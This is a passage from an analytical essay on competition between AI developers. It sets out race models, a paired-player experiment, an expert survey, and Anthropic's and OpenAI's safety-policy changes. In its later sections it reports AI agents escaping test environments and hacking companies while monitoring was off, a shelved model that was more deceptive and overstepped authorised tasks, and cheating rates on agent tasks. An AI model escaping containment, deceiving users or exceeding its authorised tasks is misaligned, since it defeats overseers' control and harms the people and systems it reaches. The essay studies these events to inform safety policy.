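Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader's exceeds the second team's by Δ. The leader's choice then follows in five steps:

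1. If the second team lets the leader win, the AI works with probability *s*, so the second team can expect *s* × (1 − *e*).
2. To overtake, the second team has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Its safety level must fall to just under *s* − Δ.
3. If it does this, it wins with an AI that works with probability *s* − Δ, so it can expect *s* − Δ.
4. It therefore holds back as long as *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
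5. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*). They explain that the second team's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3, the new safety level depends on how much the controls also raise enmity.

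| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Controls, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Controls, slightly more enmity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls, much more enmity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

The controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Here the lead grows by half, so the controls do harm if enmity rises by more than half, to above 0.75. Amodei's safety argument for chip controls is about the lead (Δ), while Rendall and colleagues' argument against provoking China is about enmity (*e*).

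Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the five steps use only the second team's. In this game, China's dread of an American victory would make an American leader less careful, while American hostility towards China would not do so by itself. China is also the country that the controls restrict.

Nobody knows how to place a real lead on this scale. The second team could cancel a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions, but no one has worked out whether Anthropic's 93-day lead over Moonshot is larger or smaller than that. The game also ends when one team wins, and until then the leader's only reason to hurry is the team behind it.

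### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled races in which teams don't know each other's capabilities, or even their own. A team may well know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
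|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

When capabilities are public, more teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases the danger. A team without it has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, while a team that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting precautions is worth the risk.

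Both results have exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If enmity is 0.5 and skill matters far more than precautions (capabilities run from 0 to 5 rather than 0 to 1), the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

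Because of public tests, today's developers are fairly close to the case where every team knows the others' capabilities, though not those of unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep this knowledge secret where enmity or capability is high. They also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which is one of the few ways to lower enmity.

### A race with a clock

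This game leaves out time, so it can't show how much a race speeds up development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds dates and numbers. It models three equal labs during a *takeoff*, the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months regardless of that choice. Safety research builds up knowledge, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

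Two forces push the labs to hurry. One is a *contest* for a commercial prize, in which finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5. The other is a *shared hazard*, since a catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. A lab that slows down therefore also makes its rivals safer, but it gets nothing for protecting them.

Gan calculates when each of three labs would accept one more month of delay. If all three wait, each loses 0.25% of its payoff, because money next month is worth slightly less than money now. A rule making all three wait is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points. A lab that waits alone loses another 2.5%, because its odds of winning fall, and it removes only a third of the hazard that joint waiting would remove. So a lab would choose to wait alone only if joint waiting lowered the hazard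 by 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), or about 8.3 percentage points, which is 33 times the threshold for a common rule.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
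| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Neither the contest nor the shared hazard alone explains the race, since removing either one makes the labs much slower. In Gan's analysis, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%. The average is 65%, so the contest is the larger force in this scenario, though by much less than the 91% figure suggests.

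The common rule in the table is close to a pause. It lasts almost six years, during which the labs' computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold, but they use almost none of it to build better models. Investors might not fund that. A rule that could add only a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, down from 75%.

### One careful lab, open research and the accord

If one of the three labs in Gan's model adopts the common rule on its own, it cuts capability research to 0.06%, while its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points to 57%. That drop is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. This supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause alone, though in this scenario a pause by one company would still reduce the risk.

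When one lab cuts back, its rivals don't always slow down too. With three labs, a small cut by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times the rest of the business, so a small cut has no effect on the rivals.

Full openness removes the race in this model. If every lab immediately published each discovery about capabilities, all three would have the same technology and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also raise the danger for all three, so each lab would weigh all of that danger against its own gain. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

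In practice, publication would have to be complete and immediate for this to work. A lab that published six months late would have a six-month head start, which would bring back part of the contest, and keeping some research private would have the same effect. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. An American government that wanted the benefits of full openness would have to give up most of the secrecy needed to keep technology from those rivals, or find a way to share discoveries only among American companies.

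Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026 and concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed or reduce what each company gains from hurrying. The accord's audits might still lead companies to put more into safety. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe while racing would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The labs would offset some of the safety gain by going faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. These figures indicate what more safety work could achieve, but they don't predict the accord's effect, because the accord doesn't require the 25% share and the model can't show how well audits work.

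### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to align, and gave the figures "for the sake of example". It also supplied the number of labs and a guess that strict, independently checked risk limits would reduce the 75% to around 40%.

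Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The first row of the table is therefore an assumption, and only the differences between it and the other rows are results. Those differences depend on how quickly Gan assumes labs learn from safety research. If they learned nothing from it, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down, because a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure to dangerous models.

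The main contrast holds even when the estimated danger is much lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the shared hazard becomes the larger factor.

With some other inputs, no strength of contest makes the labs choose 50%. This happens if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe. It also happens if independently checked risk limits would leave more than a 49% chance of catastrophe, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models around rather than from training new ones. The labs still race in these cases, but the model doesn't explain why they would choose 50%. With a nine-month takeoff and the original contest, for example, they put 95% of their computing power into capability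 research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, below the 12% threshold, although those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

### More firms, and more chips for each

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, but the result is similar, with the chance of catastrophe rising from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

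These figures support denying a competitor frontier technology if that would drive it out of the race. They don't apply to a competitor that is only slowed down, because the labs in Gan's model are equals. With fewer chips, Moonshot would still be a competitor and could still cause an accident.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when an industry has more than a certain number of firms, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related pressure, in which rivals undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence.

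Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This could also explain Anthropic's requests for regulation, which some critics see as a way to burden its competitors. Both explanations assume that the company is self-interested, but in Bueno de Mesquita's, the rules it wants would make everyone safer.

Restricting firms' resources can increase risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Extra computing power can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has enough for both safety and speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private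 firms to be more careful. Chip controls follow part of this advice if they keep Chinese firms out of the race, but they do the opposite if those firms stay in and cut back on safety first.

The economists also conclude that if one firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan's result is less encouraging, since even if one lab stops almost completely, this brings only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

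### Restraint that a rival can see

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout the takeoff. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm's top speed. There is no risk unless the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A disaster can then happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits. In this game, pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

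In one example, safety advances at half of top speed. A firm's own progress at top speed makes its profits grow at a rate of 2 per period, and its rival's progress at top speed reduces that growth by 1. Each firm's profits therefore grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace, advancing only as fast as safety does. Because pacing lowers each firm's growth by 0.5, both prefer to race unless racing brings a disaster risk of at least 0.5 per period.

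A firm whose rival will race no matter what has more to lose by slowing down. It gives up half of its own growth, a rate of 1, and its rival does not slow down in return. It should race unless the risk is above 1.

Racing is the only lasting outcome when the risk is below 0.5. Above 1, endless racing breaks down because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Suppose the risk is 0.9 and the leader's capability is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of its rival's. If the leader's profits start at 1 per period and it discounts the future heavily, racing for ever is worth 0.345. Slowing down until its rival catches up is worth 0.370 if both then pace, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader should therefore slow down only if it trusts the rival to pace after catching up. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke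 and Futerman see between governments.

The firms in this model accept risks that would alarm most people. Both prefer to race until the risk reaches 0.5, which means about a 39% chance of disaster within a year if a period is a year. They race at such high risks because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. The two economists note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. The faster a firm's profits grow with each new AI model, the higher the risk at which self-interest alone would make it stop.

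Pacing also depends on how soon firms can detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh consider AI models that a firm develops in secret and reveals only at release. During the delay before release, a cheating firm can race while its rival still paces, and it keeps the lead it has built after the rival finds out. In the example, with both firms level, pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and up to 0.417 if the rival never notices, and it becomes the better choice once the delay exceeds about 0.6 of a period.

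An embedded evaluator who reported on unreleased models would shorten that delay, which would give rivals grounds to slow down. This is a much stronger reason for embedded evaluators than the hope that they will catch safety faults. The reports wouldn't help if the risk were below 0.5, because the firms would then race even if they could see each other's progress.

Transparency works less well if a firm can't start again after stopping, as in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Each firm wants to stop second, so that its rival is stuck with weaker technology. If a firm learns immediately that its rival has stopped, both stop at or before a definite point. If it learns too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

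Doubts about the rival make this worse. When each firm thinks the other will quite likely never stop, they always race to disaster. At a middling level of trust, both may stop at once or never stop. Somewhat faster news about the rival can then remove the safe outcome, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Very fast news restores the safe outcome. A few early inspections might therefore be worse than none, and developers are more likely to risk a pause they can reverse.

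### What changes when the assumptions change

The most widely shared conclusion is that having more competitors increases the danger, though Armstrong and colleagues found an exception for teams that know only their own capability. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their games don't test the effect of adding competitors.

In most of the models, a race is also more dangerous when winning matters more. In Gan's model, doubling the strength of the contest raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, and halving it lowers the chance to 49%. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop by time 1.0 if they split the market evenly whatever they build, but may go on until 3.5 if better technology brings a larger share.

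But fear of the rival can also encourage restraint. If a rival's progress at top speed reduced a firm's growth by 1.5 instead of 1 in the pacing example, it would be less profitable for both firms to race, and they could sustain pacing at a risk of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Enmity makes teams reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' game because they can only try to get ahead of each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also restrain each other.

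Information has opposite effects in different models for a similar reason. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning about a close rival only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that can respond to what they observe can make their own restraint conditional on their rival's. Real developers are closer to the second case, since they release models every few weeks and constantly react to each other. Full openness in Gan's sense means sharing the technology itself, which goes beyond reporting progress. An evaluator could tell OpenAI that Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how Claude works.

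The models disagree most about how the size of a lead affects the leader's behaviour. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the leader can pace only by letting its rival catch up, because the rival races for as long as it is behind. A leader that is 0.1 ahead will let the rival catch up if it expects the rival to pace afterwards. But if the risk above the safety line is a constant 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead prefers to race for ever, because it has more to lose by waiting.

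Supporters of denial could answer that chip controls are meant to stop the rival from catching up at all. Fudenberg and Koh don't model such controls, but their formulas allow a rough check. Suppose the rival is permanently too slow to close the gap. By pacing, the leader would give up a growth rate of 1 to avoid a risk of 0.9, so it races. The rival's speed doesn't affect this choice, because its progress reduces the leader's profits by the same amount whether the leader races or paces. Two firms at the same level of technology could pace at the same risk, since each one's pacing would keep the other from racing.

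The models' results conflict because their leaders have different reasons to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader hurries only because someone might overtake it, so a longer lead removes its motive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also earns more from every improvement, so it would want to go faster even with nobody behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both motives. Chip controls can weaken their fear of being overtaken by a Chinese company, but they don't reduce the profit from a better AI model, and may increase it by removing a cheaper competitor.

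## Whether competition has made developers less careful in practice

In mathematical models of the race, corner-cutting follows from assumptions about what developers want. There is much less evidence about how people and companies behave when a rival is close. It comes mainly from one laboratory game, a large survey of experts, and the policies and decisions of a few companies. Company decisions are the hardest to interpret, because a developer may test too little for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as overconfidence or a shortage of staff. A decision is strong evidence when the company itself gives competition as the reason, but weaker when competition is only a plausible cause.

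### A race between two volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player could see the other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

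Each race lasted at least five rounds. After that it had a 20% chance of ending each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it. The rounds paid little. Each player got 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player got 0.6.

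At the end of the game, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people with a greater taste for risk, as measured by a separate choice between gambles, to choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither. In 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, and taste for risk made no clear difference.

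The rules of the game may explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. The average race should last nine rounds. Over nine rounds, the payoffs give a player these average earnings, in units:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

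A single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always plays Safe. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% lowers the value of that move only from 103 to 99 units. Taking a small risk in this game was therefore very profitable in every group, so the failed prediction doesn't show that people ignore danger.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the other groups behaved, and the 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others. (One caption in the paper reverses this result, but it is consistent with both the regressions and the discussion.) People therefore seem to respond to differences in risk when they are large enough, although the 10% group played later and may have differed in other ways.

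### Copying a rival, and falling behind

When the data did not support their predictions, the researchers searched it for other patterns. Such a search can turn up coincidences, so the patterns they found need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The strongest pattern was that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The odds of switching were about 1.9 times as high. But in the preplanned analysis, which accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the figure falls to 1.3 and could be due to chance, so the rival's latest move may matter less than the pair's general habits.

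The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, falling behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again. At most, the experiment suggests that falling behind tempts careful players to choose Unsafe.

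Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these patterns as causal, because each choice depends on everything both players did before it. The players were also members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland, playing for a few pounds. They had no safety staff, regulators or reputation to consider.

The game also differs from AI development because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an accident with a frontier model could harm millions of people who had no part in the decision. A selfish company would take more risks if the harm fell on others, but a person with a conscience might take fewer. The experiment can't show which tendency would be stronger.

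### What experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used a three-round Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

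Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They estimated about a 21% chance for each of the other two risks.

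The experts also thought that precautions would work well against competitive dynamics. With practical and affordable measures, they put the chance of catastrophe from these dynamics at 7%, while five other risks stayed above 10%. They saw racing as very dangerous but easier to fix than, for example, the concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues note that high estimates have more room to fall, which could account for part of the improvement.

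On a different question, however, where all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. The most common was weapons and cyberattacks, which 27% of experts chose.

These numbers are forecasts, so they can't settle whether competition makes developers careless. The description the experts rated also already assumed that a race makes unsafe releases more likely. The panel overlapped with the people who had developed the theory. Stephen Cave, who warned of an AI race in 2018, took part. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that warning with him, and The Anh Han, who helped conceive the experiment with paired players, co-authored the study, and many of its co-authors served on the panel. Agreement between the theory and the survey is therefore weaker support than it would be if the two groups were separate.

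### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework in February 2026 is the clearest case of a developer blaming competition for a weaker safety commitment. The company had described the previous edition, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets different rules.

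| Situation | Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Anthropic's policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Restrict release and pause the training of stronger models, unless interim measures give the same protection | No automatic pause, but regular public reports on the risks that remain |
| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must admit the danger and press the US government to act | Anthropic keeps to its own plans, but treats stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry |
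| Anthropic has a clear lead | The ordinary rule applies | Delay until it can show that the danger is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | The ordinary rule applies | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |

A footnote to Anthropic's old promise already allowed an exception. Anthropic reasoned there that if another developer was creating a serious danger anyway, Anthropic's own contribution would be small. But several companies can use this reasoning at once, each truthfully calling its own share of the risk small even though together they create all of it.

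In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem" but says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses alone, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore weakened its promise because of competition it expected to face later. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level, so a pause would have done little to persuade governments or other companies to act. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, but longer laboratory studies remained inconclusive. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against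 the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who led the rewrite gives most weight to flaws in the old design. The employee says the old rules would probably have required protection against state-backed hackers within about two years. Anthropic could have met that deadline only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the use of its models so much that the effect would be similar.

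A company with no rivals would have had the same engineering problem, but it could have waited. The writer accepts that slowing down might have been right if the rest of the industry had been sure to do the same. So even in the account with the least discussion of competition, competition helps explain why Anthropic changed the rule instead of obeying it. Similarly, The Wall Street Journal reported that competitive pressure was behind the change, and Zvi Mowshowitz judged that report oversimplified but not wrong.

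A developer can weaken a promise without becoming less careful in practice. Anthropic kept its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also introduced the public risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and outside review of some of them. The rewrite removed a restriction on future models, and outsiders can't know whether that restriction would have led Anthropic to pause in 2026.

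The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead puts in writing Amodei's argument that a lead gives a developer time to be careful. It applies only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead "significant". Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI is a competitor, so a long lead over Moonshot alone would not be enough. The latest edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

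### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI also has a policy on responding to rivals. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company holds back a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of releasing it. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this.

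Here OpenAI gives competition as the reason for a change it might one day make. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions don't allow OpenAI to make the change without announcing it. Anyone could check whether it had made an announcement, but OpenAI makes the judgements about risk itself.

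In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both had policies that let them relax their safeguards if another developer was careless. A single reckless release could have led both companies to do so, much as an Unsafe move by one player in the experiment tended to come before an Unsafe move by the other.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 resembled the event that OpenAI had in mind, since the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But K3 may not have been dangerous enough to count as a high-risk system, because the best American models got much further in government tests. In the following months, OpenAI said it was moving towards stricter requirements. This one example can't show how OpenAI would respond to a careless rival that was ahead of it.

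### Ignored warnings and unguarded tests

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had set safety warnings aside. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly concerned that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

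These accounts are evidence that some insiders think their employers take too many risks. They bear on competition only if managers overruled the warnings to keep up with a rival, since managers without rivals also ignore warnings, either to save money or because they disagree.

It is at least plausible that competition has made developers less careful, because so much money depends on staying ahead. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and felt pressure to justify those valuations with ever better models. Goldman Sachs expected spending on AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that people at the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

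Pressure from investors is easy to confuse with pressure from rivals, though. Even a monopoly's investors would want new products and higher profits. A rival adds the fear that customers will leave if the next model is late, and this is the pressure that export controls or an agreement between companies might reduce.

The same uncertainty applies to the accidents of summer 2026, in which models broke out of test environments. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that developers often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring used on public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that missing safeguards and too little *red teaming*,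 in which testers try to make a model misbehave, were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents.

Developers have a legitimate reason to switch off some safeguards in such tests, because they can't find out how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic left out monitoring, which could have run in the background without changing the result. The company may have been in a hurry, or it may have believed that the model couldn't escape the test environment. Only the first explanation relates to competition, and the disclosures Gioino describes fit the second just as well.

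### When OpenAI held back a model

OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 are the best evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed that month that its agents had again escaped from a test environment, and that it paused training for the second time in three months. Pausing training sets a developer back more than delaying a release, because it also holds up the next model.

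OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

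OpenAI had a strong competitive reason to release it. In late October its best public model was one point behind Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index, so a small improvement could have put it in first place. A developer that cared only about speed would have released it and dealt with complaints later. The decision to hold it back therefore refutes the strongest version of the claim that a race forces developers to release whatever they have.

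The delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts public safety above its position in the race. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the company had a commercial reason to wait. The wait was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people, or a fault that took six months to fix.

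In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says more generally that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares, so it has an interest in appearing responsible, but the GPT-6.1 decision makes its statement more credible.

### How far close competitors differ

If competition alone decided how careful developers were, companies under similar pressure should produce similarly careful models. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

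| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, yet Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between Google's own two models is even wider. Developers evidently have a lot of freedom in how their models turn out. In this respect at least, OpenAI did not have to give up capability to make a careful model, since the model that cheated least was also one of the two most capable available. That model followed the version that OpenAI had refused to release.

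Google, one of the three leaders, had the worst result, which doesn't fit the theory that companies cut corners when they fall behind. Grok's result does fit it, because xAI isn't one of the leaders.

Cheating rates are an imperfect measure of care, because a model's behavior depends on its developer's luck and skill as well as effort. Cheating also harms the paying customer, so a developer may keep the rate low more for business reasons than out of concern for outsiders. And comparing rivals can't reveal an effect they all share. If competition had doubled every rate in the table, the models would still be in the same order.

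### Chinese developers begin to publish

Chinese developers started from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, in which just 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. She describes several changes in the weeks before December 2026:

- **Tencent** published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests for severe risks. No major Chinese AI company had done this before.
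- **DeepSeek** commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
- **Moonshot** reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- **Z.AI**, also known as Zhipu, reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and then released its weights in stages.
- **Alibaba** added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Moonshot's decision is the most surprising if followers cut corners to catch up, since the company gave up some capability while it was behind. The measure is also the best suited to an open-weight model, because anyone who runs such a model can remove a filter that checks requests, but would have to train the model further to restore an ability it lacks. Moonshot may not have sacrificed much, because few paying customers want a model for breaking into networks.

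Thorbecke attributes the changes to the debate abroad and to growing pressure from the Chinese government. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a government policy document released in September added loss of control to its list of risks. She points out that a ruling party so concerned with control has its own reasons to fear machines it cannot control. If she is right, Chinese developers are becoming more careful for the same reason Askell and colleagues gave for drug companies, that regulation raises the minimum level of safety.

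Competition could also have encouraged developers to be more careful. Foreign businesses may be more willing to adopt a Chinese model that comes with independent test results, particularly after American accusations of copying and carelessness. Alibaba's decision to keep a model closed also has a simpler commercial explanation, because the company can charge for access.

This evidence counts against the idea that a close race leads every follower to neglect safety, but it does not show that Chinese practice equals American practice. A safety report shows that a developer tested its model, but the model may still be unsafe, and Thorbecke doubts that the trend will be enough. It is too early to tell how the American restrictions of November 2026 will affect the trend, because most of this safety work must have begun before them.

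### The missing comparison

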